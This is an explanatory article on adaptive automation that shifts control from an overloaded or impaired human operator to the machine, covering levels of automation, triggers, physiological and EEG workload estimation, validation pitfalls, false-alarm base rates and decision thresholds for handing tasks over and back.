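# Adaptive autonomy: shifting control from human to machine when the operator is overloaded or impaired

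## What it means to shift control according to the operator's state

Adaptive automation changes, during operation, how much of the work the machine does and how much it leaves to the operator, the pilot, driver, controller or soldier who controls or supervises the system. The change may follow an outside event, such as an approaching missile, or an estimate of the operator's state, meaning how heavily loaded, stressed, tired or attentive the operator is at that moment. When the change follows the operator's state, the machine does more if the operator seems to be failing and less if the operator has capacity to spare.

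The idea came out of aviation. Engineers had long fixed the division of work between people and machines at the design stage, often using a list of what each does better, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts in 1951. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, traces the alternative of reassigning work during operation to a 1974 US Air Force project at the University of Illinois, which aimed to bring artificial intelligence into the cockpit. The researchers found situations in which pilot and computer chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. William Rouse, the engineer most closely associated with the idea, concluded that many functions need not be permanently assigned to either party, because both could do them acceptably. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, quote Rouse's recollection that pilots' comments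 in 1974 and 1975 ranged from careful warnings to ridicule. By 1987 he found them positive but still conservative.

Few working systems exist. In the US Army review *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) searched a decade of aviation research and narrowed the results to 133 articles. Only 13 applied adaptive automation, and most of the others were literature reviews, design specifications or conceptual papers.

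### One pilot, three designs

A pilot is descending through cloud when a controller calls with a change of runway, just as a warning light comes on for one of the engines. The pilot must enter the new approach into the flight computer, work through the engine checklist, answer the controller and keep the aircraft on its path within a couple of minutes.

Under static automation, the designers fix the division of work in advance. An autopilot that the pilot has switched on holds the flight path, and its role does not change when the pilot falls behind. Adaptable automation lets the pilot choose among levels, for example by handing over the whole descent for a while. But the pilot has to notice the need and change the settings, which Vogl and colleagues count as an extra task for someone already overtaxed. An adaptive system makes the change itself. When it detects signs that the pilot is overloaded,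 it takes over the flight path or holds back minor messages, and it returns the work once the load has fallen.

Inagaki calls a system adaptive only if a criterion, such as workload or safety, governs when functions move between human and machine. In one of Inagaki's examples, a crew has programmed an automatic landing on Runway 01, but strong south winds force a switch to Runway 19, which lacks the equipment for automatic landing and requires an approach over mountains. The pilots disengage the autopilot and fly by hand, taking control at a bad time, when they are already busy. Inagaki calls this shift dynamic rather than adaptive because no such criterion governs it.

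### Monitoring, estimation, adaptation

*Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) describes the general loop that adaptive systems run. Sensors and data feeds first monitor the person, the machine, the task and the surroundings. The system then uses these signals to estimate their state, for instance by sorting bodily measurements into levels of workload. Software combines that estimate with the list of current tasks and selects an adaptation. In the paper's example, the software determines that high workload could spoil the operator's most important task, so it passes the lower-priority tasks to the automation. It restores normal operation when the important task is over.

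Relieving the operator changes the state that the sensors measure, and the loop continues from that new state. De Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, compare this to a standard problem in control engineering. An aircraft grows lighter as it burns fuel, so an adaptive controller keeps adjusting the settings that regulate the engine. Similarly, the operator's cognition changes slowly, and the system adjusts the division of tasks in response.

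A wrong estimate can be worse than no help. Feigh and colleagues describe a pilot with a failed engine who receives routine weather updates instead of a list of nearby landing sites. They also note that researchers have studied what should start an adaptation much more than how long it should last and what should end it, even though unexpected autopilot disengagements have contributed to accidents.

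### Taking workload, taking a task, taking authority

"Giving the machine more" can mean different things. The mildest intervention reduces the operator's mental workload, the share of mental capacity that current tasks take up, but leaves every task with the operator. If an airliner's engine catches fire during takeoff, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft reaches about 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after the aircraft passes the speed beyond which the crew can no longer safely stop. The pilots still fly the aircraft and deal with the fire, but not in the same few seconds. Slowing the flow of messages or simplifying a display works the same way.

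A machine can also take over a whole task. During cruise, pilots often hand both horizontal and vertical navigation to the automation, then take one or both back for the descent. Inagaki calls this trading control. He distinguishes it from sharing control, in which person and machine work on the same function at the same time, as when a lane-keeping system adds a little torque to the driver's steering. Neither arrangement requires the machine to have the authority to overrule the person.

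Decision authority is the right to choose and carry out an action without the other party's consent. The US Navy's Aegis ship-defense system, described in the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues, is an example. In its manual mode, the operator controls everything. In a mode called "automatic special", the system prepares a missile when an enemy aircraft reaches a specified range, but the operator must press the fire button. In the fully automated mode, meant for situations that leave no time for a human response, the ship's defenses act without the operator. The preparatory work is much the same in both automatic modes, but only "automatic special" requires a person's consent to launch.

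Feigh and colleagues also distinguish responsibility, meaning who answers for the outcome. An operator can remain responsible for a result while the machine has authority over how to reach it. The operator may then lack the means to do the job, a situation that the researcher David Woods called a double bind.

### Levels of automation

Engineers describe these gradations as levels of automation, which indicate how much of a function the machine performs. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978, and most later work uses a simplified version of it.

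| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the human does it all |
| 2 | Lists the possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its own rules call for it |
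| 10 | Acts alone and disregards the human |

The human keeps final authority up to level 5. From level 6 upward, an operator who does not respond in time because they are slow, distracted or unconscious has in effect agreed.

A single level of automation is too coarse to describe a whole system, however. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. The collision-avoidance system on airliners gathers and analyzes data on nearby traffic, then suggests a single maneuver ("climb") and leaves the flying to the pilot. For air traffic control, a committee of the US National Research Council similarly favored high automation for gathering and analyzing information, but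 wanted most decisions to stay with human controllers. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens argue that the choice of level matters because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

No single level of automation is best for a given job. Inagaki reports a computer simulation of a nuclear emergency, a ruptured steam-generator tube, that compared levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6, which gives the operator a limited time to veto an action, had the shortest expected time to finish the sequence of tasks, but level 7 was best for the operator's workload.

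### Too much work and too little

Workload rises when the task demands more or the person's capacity shrinks. Capacity grows over years of training. Because fatigue reduces it within a few hours, traffic that a controller handled easily at the start of a shift can overload them by the end.

Stress is the bodily and emotional response to demands that a person finds threatening or hard to meet. It often accompanies high workload but can change when workload does not. Vogl and colleagues write that the boredom and monotony of highly automated flight may cause stress. A bored pilot already has very little to do, and a system that classified the pilot's stress as overload would take away even more work.

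Too little work is also dangerous, because attention slips and the operator loses track of the situation. De Greef and Arciszewski therefore describe the aim of adaptive automation as keeping the operator's workload within a proper range, which means that the machine must also hand work back when the operator has too little to do.

Operators lose situation awareness in such periods. Mica Endsley's 1995 model divides situation awareness into perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. The pilot with the changed runway might perceive the altitude correctly but not understand that the descent is too steep for the new approach, or might understand this but not foresee where the present path leads. Handing over a task lowers the operator's workload but can also reduce situation awareness, because the operator may stop following the part of the situation that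 went with the task.

### Rouse's case for an aid that starts the change

In 1988 Rouse argued for adaptive aiding, his term for help that comes only when human performance needs support to meet the requirements of the operation. In some cases the aid has to start the change itself rather than wait for the operator to ask, because when an aid is most needed, "humans will have few resources to devote to interacting with the aid" (Rouse, quoted by Inagaki). Instructing and supervising an aid takes mental capacity, and an operator with that much capacity left could probably do the task with little or no aid.

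Rouse and a colleague tried a simple rule of this kind in 1979. According to Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the computer took over decisions when one other task was waiting if the operator was controlling the vehicle by hand, or when three tasks were waiting if an autopilot was controlling it.

Experiments partly support the argument. Two studies that Inagaki reviews found that leaving the switch to people worked less well when workload changed abruptly, and that tired people were less likely to turn on automation they were supposed to use. In older work that Bainbridge cites, operators let the computer do most of the work when loads were light but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. However, a 1991 experiment found that people managed resources more efficiently when they invoked the automation themselves. *Initiators and Triggering Conditions for Adaptive Automation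 in Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Le Blanc and Oxstrand, 2014) reviews another study, in which people who set the automation themselves noticed changes better than people whose automation responded to their performance. They also had a higher workload, which is the drawback Rouse had in mind.

Many designers also object on principle, holding that a human must always keep final authority, including over who does what. They have a practical reason too, because if a computer that can reassign work on its own sometimes fails, operators may have to watch it constantly, which adds to their load. A designer can reduce the conflict by having the machine propose the change and wait for consent (a voluntary handoff) when time allows, and reserving forced handoffs for emergencies.

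### Five kinds of trigger

A trigger is whatever starts a change in the level of automation. De Greef and Arciszewski list five kinds, building on earlier classifications.

Critical events are the simplest trigger. The rule has the form "if event E occurs, function F passes to the machine", and it doesn't require measuring the operator. Aegis works this way. The weakness is that the rule assumes the event overloads everyone equally, when operators may differ widely. This hardly matters for faults that develop faster than people can react, and Le Blanc and Oxstrand recommend event triggers for those faults whatever else a control room uses.

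A second approach is to track the operator's performance and treat a decline as a sign of overload. Laboratory studies often measure performance on an artificial side task, which nobody can add to a real cockpit or control room. Operators who mostly monitor also do little that can be measured. By the time performance has dropped, it may be too late to help.

Physiological triggers use signals from the heart, eyes or brain. These signals are available continuously, even when the operator's hands are idle, but they lag behind events and vary between people and from day to day.

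Some models of the operator predict workload from the tasks being performed. One common model assumes that two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same mental resource, so two conversations would interfere with each other, while a conversation and a map-reading task might not. Other models compare the operator's actions with known scripts to infer what the person is trying to do. A workload model built in advance needs no sensors, but it predicts the load on a typical operator, and the actual operator may be doing worse than usual.

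Hybrid triggers combine several of these methods so that one measure can resolve ambiguity in another. For example, high physiological effort together with good performance may mean that the operator is coping by trying harder.

It is still unclear which trigger works best. Le Blanc and Oxstrand reviewed the experiments with nuclear control rooms in mind and found that no trigger was consistently better than the others. Part of the problem is that several studies of performance triggers showed only that adaptive automation beat manual control, which is weak evidence because any automation usually does so as long as it works. Only a couple of the performance-trigger studies they found showed that adaptive automation beat fixed automation, which is a harder test.

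### Bainbridge's ironies and the out-of-the-loop problem

The opposing worry predates most of these systems. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants such as power stations, where automation runs normal operation and a person takes over when something goes wrong. She argued that automating the normal work makes the person less able to take over.

Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may make the process oscillate when taking over. Knowledge of the process's current state fades faster. Bainbridge observed that manual operators came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must step in within seconds has no time to do this. People also cannot monitor in the way designers imagine. Studies of vigilance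 show that even a motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

If a computer makes the decisions because human judgment is not good enough, the human has no adequate basis for telling which ones to accept. Bainbridge called judging such decisions "an impossible task".

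People who have only been watching automation work are worse at detecting its failures and recovering from them, which researchers now call the out-of-the-loop problem. In a helicopter simulation described in the 1992 navy report, an automatic altitude hold improved performance and pilots reported low workload, but they responded significantly more slowly to unexpected events while hovering. The same report also describes results that don't fit this pattern. In a sorting task, people caught more errors when they merely monitored, and three experiments on a simulated electronic-warfare display found no effect of automation on what people remembered from the display.

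Christopher Wickens, writing later in Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, describes the conventional view that more automation improves routine performance and lowers workload, but reduces situation awareness and worsens performance when the automation fails. Wickens thinks this tradeoff is far from inevitable. He cites a 2010 analysis that he and others made of earlier studies, in which more automation did not necessarily worsen the response to failure. Feigh and colleagues summarize the same analysis less optimistically. In their summary, the harm from fallible automation did increase with the degree of automation, but it depended on how much situation awareness the operator kept. On either reading, the operator's remaining situation awareness matters a good deal, and good displays and training can probably protect some of it.

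Adaptive automation may help by leaving a task to the person except when the machine needs to take over, but each shift also has a drawback. Le Blanc and Oxstrand report an experiment in which situation awareness dropped immediately after a change in automation. Bainbridge had earlier cited a warning from Rouse's research that the operator must know which tasks the computer is handling and how. Otherwise, the person and computer have the same problems as a human team that hasn't settled who does what.

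### An early test of level and timing

Designers of adaptive systems must choose both how much control to give the machine and for how long. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, noted that no earlier study had examined the two choices together. Their subjects ran a simulated control task while monitoring a secondary display. Periods of manual control alternated with periods of low, intermediate or high automation, and the automated periods made up 20, 40 or 60 percent of the time. Fully manual and fully automated control served as comparisons. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a dissertation that appears to describe the same experiment, reports that there were thirty subjects and that the secondary task was watching gauges.

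The level of automation mostly determined performance on the main task and situation awareness. Low-level automation gave the best performance, while intermediate levels gave better situation awareness without improving performance or reducing workload. The share of time under automation mostly determined how loaded people felt and how well they did on the secondary task. The longer the machine ran the main task, the more attention people had for the other display.

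The longest automated share was the best overall, but the level of automation that was best for performance did not produce its best results at that share. A designer therefore could not get the best result simply by choosing the best level and the best share separately.

Kaber and Endsley reported that intermediate levels of automation improved situation awareness but not performance, though later writers have sometimes simplified this result. Johnson (2025) cites the experiment as showing that intermediate levels and adaptive automation improved performance and supported situation awareness, compared with fully manual or fully automatic control. The automation also switched on and off for preset shares of the task time, whether or not the subject was struggling, so the experiment could not show whether help timed to a person's need works better than the same amount of help on a fixed schedule.

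## How a machine estimates workload and stress, and how it goes wrong

To time its help well, a machine must estimate when the operator needs it, but no instrument measures mental workload or situation awareness directly. *Operator state monitoring for workload prediction and management*, which describes a US Army helicopter-simulator study, treats both as quantities that engineers must infer from ratings, task measures and bodily signals. These signals also change for reasons unrelated to workload.

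### What the signals respond to

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Analysts usually split the recording into frequency bands and measure the power in each. *Machine learning performance in EEG-based mental workload classification across task types* (Pušica, Mijović and colleagues, 2025) reviews 83 studies and reports that as a task gets harder, theta power (4 to 7 Hz) usually rises over the front of the head and alpha power (8 to 12 Hz) falls further back. EEG follows brain activity within milliseconds, although measuring the power in a band takes about a second of signal.

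The bands are ambiguous, however, because theta power also rises in some people when they become drowsy, so a hard-working pilot and a drowsy one can produce similar readings. Talking, squinting and head movements also contaminate the recording. In one experiment in the review, people did the same set of piloting tasks while exercising on a treadmill or a stationary bicycle. A classifier told two levels of workload apart with 70.8% accuracy for people on the treadmill but only 56.7% for people on the bicycle, compared with about 50% for guessing.

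Heart rate responds to mental and physical demands within seconds. Heart rate variability, the variation in the time between beats, tends to fall as mental demand rises, but measuring it takes many beats. *Real-Time Neurophysiological and Subjective Indices of Cognitive Engagement in High-Speed Flight* (D'Alessandro, Mackie and colleagues, 2024) calculated variability over a rolling 60-second window for six experienced US Army pilots flying simulated scout missions. Ten seconds into an emergency, most of that window still covers the time before it. Exertion, posture, breathing and caffeine also affect the heart, and speech changes breathing. To keep the recordings clean, the researchers asked the pilots to speak only when necessary, which pilots could hardly do in a real emergency.

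The pupil widens slightly with mental effort, within about a second. Light can change its diameter by several millimeters, far more than effort does, so a glance from a dim instrument panel to a bright window can hide the effect. Gaze shows at once where a person is looking, but people can look at a warning without taking it in. People tend to blink less during demanding visual work and more often or for longer when tired, but dry air and contact lenses also change blinking.

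Skin conductance rises when the sweat glands become active, usually one to several seconds after the trigger, and takes longer to fall. Fright, excitement, effort, heat and exercise can all raise it, as can a deep breath. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) asked people to take a deep breath and hold it to check that the skin sensors worked.

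Under stress, people often speak faster and at a higher pitch. They also raise their voices over engine noise, which can lead the machine to overestimate stress, and an operator who says nothing provides no voice signal.

Task behavior includes reaction times, errors, steering corrections and how often an operator switches between displays. A machine can record it without sensors on the body, and it is directly relevant to the work. But the machine gets new data only when the operator acts, and people work differently. For example, an experienced controller may rarely check a display because they already know what it will show.

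### Arousal, effort, stress and incapacity

Arousal is how activated the body is, and effort is how much mental capacity a person puts into a task. Incapacity means the person cannot do the task to the required standard. Stress is different from all three, since even boredom can cause it. A system that measures one of these but acts as if it had measured another can do the wrong thing.

A pilot who has just run to the aircraft is highly aroused but may have nothing to do yet. Effort can even fall as a task gets harder. In an n-back task, people watch a stream of letters or numbers and report whether the current one matches the one shown n places earlier. Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues (2025) used data from a six-back task in *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics*. They suspect that many participants gave up, which would have made it less taxing than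 the three-back version.

The worst error is mistaking incapacity for low workload. An unconscious pilot makes no effort and shows little arousal, so an overload detector could classify that pilot as comfortable. An adaptive system that follows the detector might then hand work back to the pilot.

*Synheart Capacity* (2026) attempts to separate effort from stress by labeling them separately in wearable-sensor recordings from 21 people. In one condition, experimenters interrupted people's work, and it was unclear whether this should count as high effort. Excluding that condition's effort labels from training improved effort classification by 7.3%. The model's average balanced accuracy across effort and stress was 0.711 on people it had not been trained on. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy in each class, so guessing scores 0.5 when there are two classes.

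### From raw signal to probability

*k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy* (White and Power, 2023) describes the usual processing steps. The system records a signal, removes contamination, cuts the recording into short windows and calculates features, numbers that summarize each window. A classifier trained on earlier recordings then uses the features to estimate the person's mental state.

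The experiment by Smith and colleagues illustrates the early steps. They filtered out EEG frequencies below 0.5 Hz and above 50 Hz, split the recording into components and discarded those from eye and muscle movements. They then calculated the power in each frequency band over four-second windows. They took features such as blink rate, average pupil diameter and fixation length from the eye tracker. They expressed features relative to a resting baseline, since a heart rate of 80 might be normal for one person and high for another.

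A simple classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score, s. It converts the score into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), so a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 2 becomes about 0.88. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit a set of labeled examples. The output is therefore the probability that a window belongs with the examples labeled "high workload". Whether it also indicates how likely the operator is to fail depends on the labels.

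### Labels without a ground truth

Pušica and colleagues found that researchers label workload by the difficulty of the task, by people's own ratings or by their performance.

Labels based on difficulty assume that a harder condition increases everyone's workload. That assumption fails when the task becomes too hard, because people start making errors or give up, and nobody can then tell how hard they are working. A classifier trained on these labels may also learn to detect something other than workload. If the hard version of a task adds radio calls, for example, the classifier can score well by detecting that the person is listening. The reviewers therefore prefer experiments in which the harder condition presents the same subtasks more often. Accuracy in those experiments was much lower. The best results they list include 76% for two levels of a piloting task and 55% for four levels of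 an air traffic task, in which the classifier could not separate the two highest levels.

Ratings capture the person's own experience, but people use scales differently. D'Alessandro and colleagues had pilots rate their workload every 30 seconds by pressing one of five buttons, and compared the ratings with an EEG engagement index, the ratio of beta power to alpha plus theta power. With the same pilots and sensors, the average correlation was 0.45 in a mission through a narrow canyon but −0.18 in a mission along a river, where the confidence interval included zero. Without an independent measure of workload, we can't tell whether the ratings or the index was inaccurate on the river.

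Self-ratings also made one model look far more accurate than it was. In a public dataset, 48 people each gave one rating for a single period of work and one for a single period of rest. A model trained and tested on the same people was 99% accurate at predicting from EEG which of three levels a rating fell into, but the same kind of model was only 66.8% accurate on new people. EEG is distinctive enough to identify individuals, so the first model could in effect recognize each person and reproduce that person's rating.

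Performance is closest to what a designer cares about, but performance labels, like performance triggers, may classify an operator as fine until just before the operator fails.

### How random splits flatter a classifier

Experimenters typically hold workload at one level for several minutes and cut the recording into windows of a few seconds. Windows from the same few minutes resemble one another for reasons besides workload. Schroeder and colleagues point out that nervous participants relax, drowsiness builds up, sensors shift, and people with tired eyes start to squint, which adds muscle activity to the EEG. If researchers divide the windows at random into training and test sets, most test windows will have been recorded close in time to a training window. The classifier can then score well by matching these neighbors. Overlapping windows make this worse because they share data.

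White and Power demonstrated the problem with recordings of 15 people who watched film clips chosen to evoke various emotions. For each pair of emotions, they swapped the labels on half the clips, so the labels carried no information about emotion. With random splits, a classifier still scored 92.1% on the swapped labels in one comparison, against 90.9% on the true ones. When they kept all the windows from a clip together in either the training or the test set, no result on the swapped labels was significantly better than chance. In an experiment of their own, random splits overestimated accuracy by up to 25%, while keeping blocks together underestimated it by up to 11%.

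Schroeder and colleagues ran the same comparison on workload, using three n-back datasets with 74 people in total. They tested four classifiers, and the table shows the two they expected to be least and most prone to exploit such time-related patterns.

| Way of splitting the data | Least prone classifier | Most prone classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the first block, test on later ones | 59.4% | 65.9% |
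| Hold out one whole block at a time | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| Hold out consecutive segments, ignoring blocks | 65.0% | 81.8% |
| Shuffle all windows at random | 66.0% | 85.2% |

The windows did not overlap, so the inflation came entirely from slow changes over the session. A working system always faces the conditions in the first row, since it must learn from earlier data and predict what comes later. Random splits can also lead researchers to choose the wrong classifier. The one that scored 85.2% did worse than a competitor in the strictest test on the smaller differences in workload. Of the 83 studies that Pušica and colleagues reviewed, 37% used random splits.

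### New people, new days and new tasks

Even a well-tested classifier loses accuracy when the operator changes. People differ in anatomy and physiology, and these differences can be larger than the effect of workload. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026), a survey of deep-learning methods, attributes this drop to overfitting to person-specific signals. *ProtoGIB-Workload* (2026), which tested a method on air traffic controllers and others, similarly warns that models can use stable personal traits as shortcuts.

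Other signals have the same problem. In *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026), a model based on facial movement reached 43.1% accuracy on new people, while one based on task performance reached 51.3%. The best combination of the two reached only 52.9%.

A change of day also lowers accuracy, even for the same person. The electrodes sit slightly differently, and the person may have slept badly or had more coffee. *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2026) tested whether EEG could show that a passenger had noticed a danger. Every model did worse on recordings from a different day, with balanced accuracy ranging from 0.541 to 0.770.

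Transferring a classifier to a new task is probably hardest of all, because different tasks use different mental resources. Gallegos Ayala, Haslacher and colleagues (2023) note in *Assessment of mental workload across cognitive tasks using a passive brain-computer interface* that classifiers trained on one task do not generalize well to others. In an experiment described by Pušica and colleagues, classifiers were 86 to 89% accurate within each of three fairly similar memory tasks, but did worse than chance when trained on one and tested on another. In another study, a model trained on an n-back task produced estimates unrelated to the difficulty of a flight simulation. Transfer has worked between tasks that closely resemble each other, such as an n-back task and mental arithmetic with a memory component, where accuracy reached 89%.

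These results suggest that designers should calibrate a system to each operator, using tasks that resemble the real job, and regularly recalibrate it the same way. That is feasible for a pilot who flies the same aircraft every week, but much harder for the driver of a rental car.

### Three recent estimators

Smith and colleagues tried to predict situation awareness. Thirty-one people worked for 24 minutes on a simulated piloting task in which they monitored gauges, tracked a target when the autopilot failed, changed radio frequencies and balanced fuel tanks. They wore sensors that recorded brain activity, blood oxygen in the brain, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance. The experimenters stopped the task twelve times, blanked the displays and asked 18 yes-or-no questions about what was happening, what it meant and what would happen next. The answers make better labels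 than self-ratings because the questions test what a person actually knows, though nobody can stop a real flight to ask them.

The researchers measured success with Q², the share of the variation in unseen scores that a model predicts. A perfect model gets 1, and one that always guesses the average gets 0. Their basic models got 0.14 for perceiving the situation, 0.00 for understanding it, 0.26 for foreseeing what came next and 0.36 for the total score. Making a separate prediction from each sensor and then combining the predictions raised the result for the total score to 0.41, and using only EEG and eye tracking raised it to 0.48. None of 50 models trained on shuffled scores did as well as those trained on the real scores.

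These figures may still be too high. Every participant contributed data to both training and testing, and each score was an average over three neighboring trials, so training and test scores could partly come from the same answers. Shuffling does not rule this out, because it also breaks up the sequences of neighboring trials. White and Power's scrambling test exposed the problem because it kept such sequences intact.

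The researchers doubt that their predictions are accurate enough to use in real time. They explain that precision matters because an adaptive system should give tasks back to an operator whose situation awareness has slipped a little, to keep the operator involved, but take tasks away if that awareness has collapsed. An error in the estimate could therefore make the system do the opposite of what it should.

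In a master's thesis at the University of Colorado, *Real-time Cognitive State Estimates Modeling Using Embedded Measures for Adaptive Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Huertas (2025) estimated workload, trust and situation awareness together without body sensors. Twenty-four people supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system while an automated assistant diagnosed faults and proposed fixes. The models used inputs such as the number of warnings, how often people switched displays and how much time they spent on a secondary task. Questionnaires after each trial supplied the labels.

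Huertas trained the models on 17 people, tested them on the other seven and repeated this with 100 random splits of the group. The average error for workload was 1.74 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.85 for always guessing the middle of the scale. For trust the error was 8.75 against 18.19, and for situation awareness 5.85 against 13.94. Testing on new people is stricter than the test by Smith and colleagues, but guessing the middle is a lenient baseline. If most people trust the assistant, for example, the average rating would be a better guess. The models also needed enough people to learn from. When Huertas cut one group from 14 people to ten, the workload error rose from 1.25 to 2.98, which is worse than guessing the middle.

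*A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026) describes an estimator that produces a set of possible values instead of a single best guess. It requires only that random disturbances stay within certain limits, whereas most estimators require them to follow a known probability distribution. The estimator tracked trust, perceived risk and workload, each on a scale from 0 to 1, in twenty people driving a simulator with conditional automation, meaning that the car could drive itself but the driver had to be ready to intervene. Drivers could switch the automation on or off, and construction zones made some stretches harder.

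For each state, the model has the form

next value = a × current value + b × road complexity + c + disturbance

with a, b and c fitted to the individual driver. Every second, the estimator calculates all the values that the driver could have reached. It then discards those that do not fit whether the driver is using the automation, and, when the driver has just answered a question about their state, those that do not fit the answer. If no values remain, the model must be wrong, and the system refits it at the next answer.

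The researchers left out five drivers, two because they crashed and three because they never changed their use of the automation during the training part of the drive. For 11 of the others, the estimate agreed with at least 75% of the driver's later self-reports. However, an estimate that covers more of the possible range is more likely to agree. The estimates for two drivers agreed every time, but they covered an average of 38% of the range for one driver and only 0.4% for the other.

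The estimates also helped predict whether a driver would be using the automation 15 to 60 seconds later. The researchers scored these predictions by how often a moment with the automation on received a higher predicted probability of use than a moment with it off, so guessing scores 0.5. The set-based estimator averaged 0.74 to 0.82, and a standard probabilistic method averaged 0.71 to 0.76. However, drivers may switch the automation on because they trust it or because they are overloaded. For one driver, trust and perceived risk explained the choice, and the estimator did not track workload at all.

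### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector raises an alarm in 80% of the time windows in which the operator is overloaded (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 90% of the others (its specificity). The probability that an alarm is correct also depends on how common overload is. The table compares 1,000 windows in a laboratory trial where the operator is overloaded half the time with 1,000 in a job where the operator is overloaded 2% of the time.

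| | Overload 50% of the time | Overload 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Overloaded windows | 500 | 20 |
| True alarms (80% of these) | 400 | 16 |
| Other windows | 500 | 980 |
| False alarms (10% of these) | 50 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 400 of 450, or 89% | 16 of 114, or 14% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but in the second column six out of seven alarms are false. Most laboratory experiments resemble the first column, because researchers want similar amounts of data from each condition, but most real work is probably closer to the second.

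A classifier trained on balanced data gives probabilities that are correct only if overload is as common as normal work. In that case, a probability of 0.89 means the odds of overload are about 8 to 1. If overload takes up only 2% of the time, those odds must be multiplied by 2/98, which lowers the probability to 0.14. A designer who skips this correction will greatly overestimate how often the operator needs help.

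### When to hand over

A handover can be right even if the alarm was false, depending on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the operator is impaired. Let N be the expected loss if a normal operator keeps the task, and I the expected loss if an impaired operator does. If the machine takes the task, the expected loss is M + C, where M comes from the machine's own performance and C from the transfer itself, including confusion and lost situation awareness.

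Leaving the task with the operator has an expected loss of p × I + (1 − p) × N, and handing it over has an expected loss of M + C. Handing over is better when

p × I + (1 − p) × N > M + C

which rearranges to

p > (M + C − N) / (I − N)

With M = 10, C = 5, N = 2 and I = 100, the threshold is 13/98, or about 0.13. The loss is 13 for an unnecessary handover and 85 for a missed one, so several false alarms are acceptable for each real case caught. With these values, the alarm that was right only 14% of the time just justifies a handover.

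If the transfer cost doubles to 10, the threshold rises to 0.18 and the same alarm is no longer enough to justify a takeover. If M + C is smaller than N, the machine should always do the task, and there is no need to estimate the operator's state. If M + C is larger than I, the machine should never take over. The machine's loss can also change from moment to moment, for example when bad weather blinds its sensors, and the threshold should change with it.

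The rule also requires p to be the probability that the operator is impaired. A classifier trained to separate easy from difficult tasks estimates the probability that the task is difficult, and many people handle difficult tasks well. Using that estimate as p would take work away from operators who are coping.

Milder help is justified at a lower probability of impairment, p. If an alert adds a loss of 2 through distraction but cuts the loss from an impaired operator from 100 to 50, it is worth giving whenever p exceeds 2/50, or 0.04. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) gives a driving example in which a slight alert may be enough to prevent a collision if the car detects inattention early, but the car has to brake hard if the driver does not respond. A fast but uncertain estimate can therefore be more useful than an accurate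 one that arrives late, if the first response is mild.

### Delay, smoothing and rapid switching

If the detector in the example classifies a new window every two seconds, it produces about three false alarms a minute for an operator who is fine. A system that acted on each of them would keep taking tasks and giving them back. The usual remedy is smoothing, which means averaging several windows or waiting for several alarms in a row.

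Smoothing reduces false takeovers but slows detection. If the system waits for three alarms in a row, and errors in different windows are independent, false takeovers drop to about one every 37 minutes. But the average time to detect a real overload rises from 2.5 seconds to about 9.5. That delay may be acceptable in a control room but too long in a car. The benefit is also smaller in practice because errors are not independent. For example, an operator squinting into the sun may trigger false alarms for minutes at a time.

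An estimate that hovers around a single threshold will still cause rapid switching. Engineers avoid this by using separate thresholds, a higher one for turning the help on and a lower one for turning it off. The cost of a transfer implies such a gap by itself. Once the machine has the task, keeping it there costs M, while returning it costs C plus the expected loss under the operator. Returning the task is better only when

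p < (M − C − N) / (I − N)

if the transfer costs the same in both directions. With the same numbers as before, this is 3/98, or about 0.03. The machine should take the task when p rises above 0.13, return it when p falls below 0.03 and otherwise leave things as they are. The more disruptive a transfer is, the wider this gap should be.

### When help removes the signal

Even with separate thresholds for taking over a task and returning it, the system can keep passing the task back and forth. If the machine takes over the radio and this works, the operator's workload falls, and so does the estimate. The system then returns the radio, the workload rises again and the cycle repeats. Each estimate is correct, but to decide whether to return a task, the system needs to know what the operator's workload would be with the task back, and the current signals only reflect the workload without it.

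One solution is to keep the help on for a minimum time, and another is to return the task when the situation that caused the overload has ended, for example when the aircraft has landed. A designer can also add a model that predicts how returning a task would affect workload. Measurements of task behavior cannot predict this, because an operator who is no longer steering makes no steering errors.

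If the machine takes over and nothing goes wrong, nobody can tell whether it prevented a failure or interrupted an operator who was coping. Records from normal use therefore do not show how many takeovers were unnecessary. To find out, designers need simulator trials in which the system sometimes detects overload but does not act.

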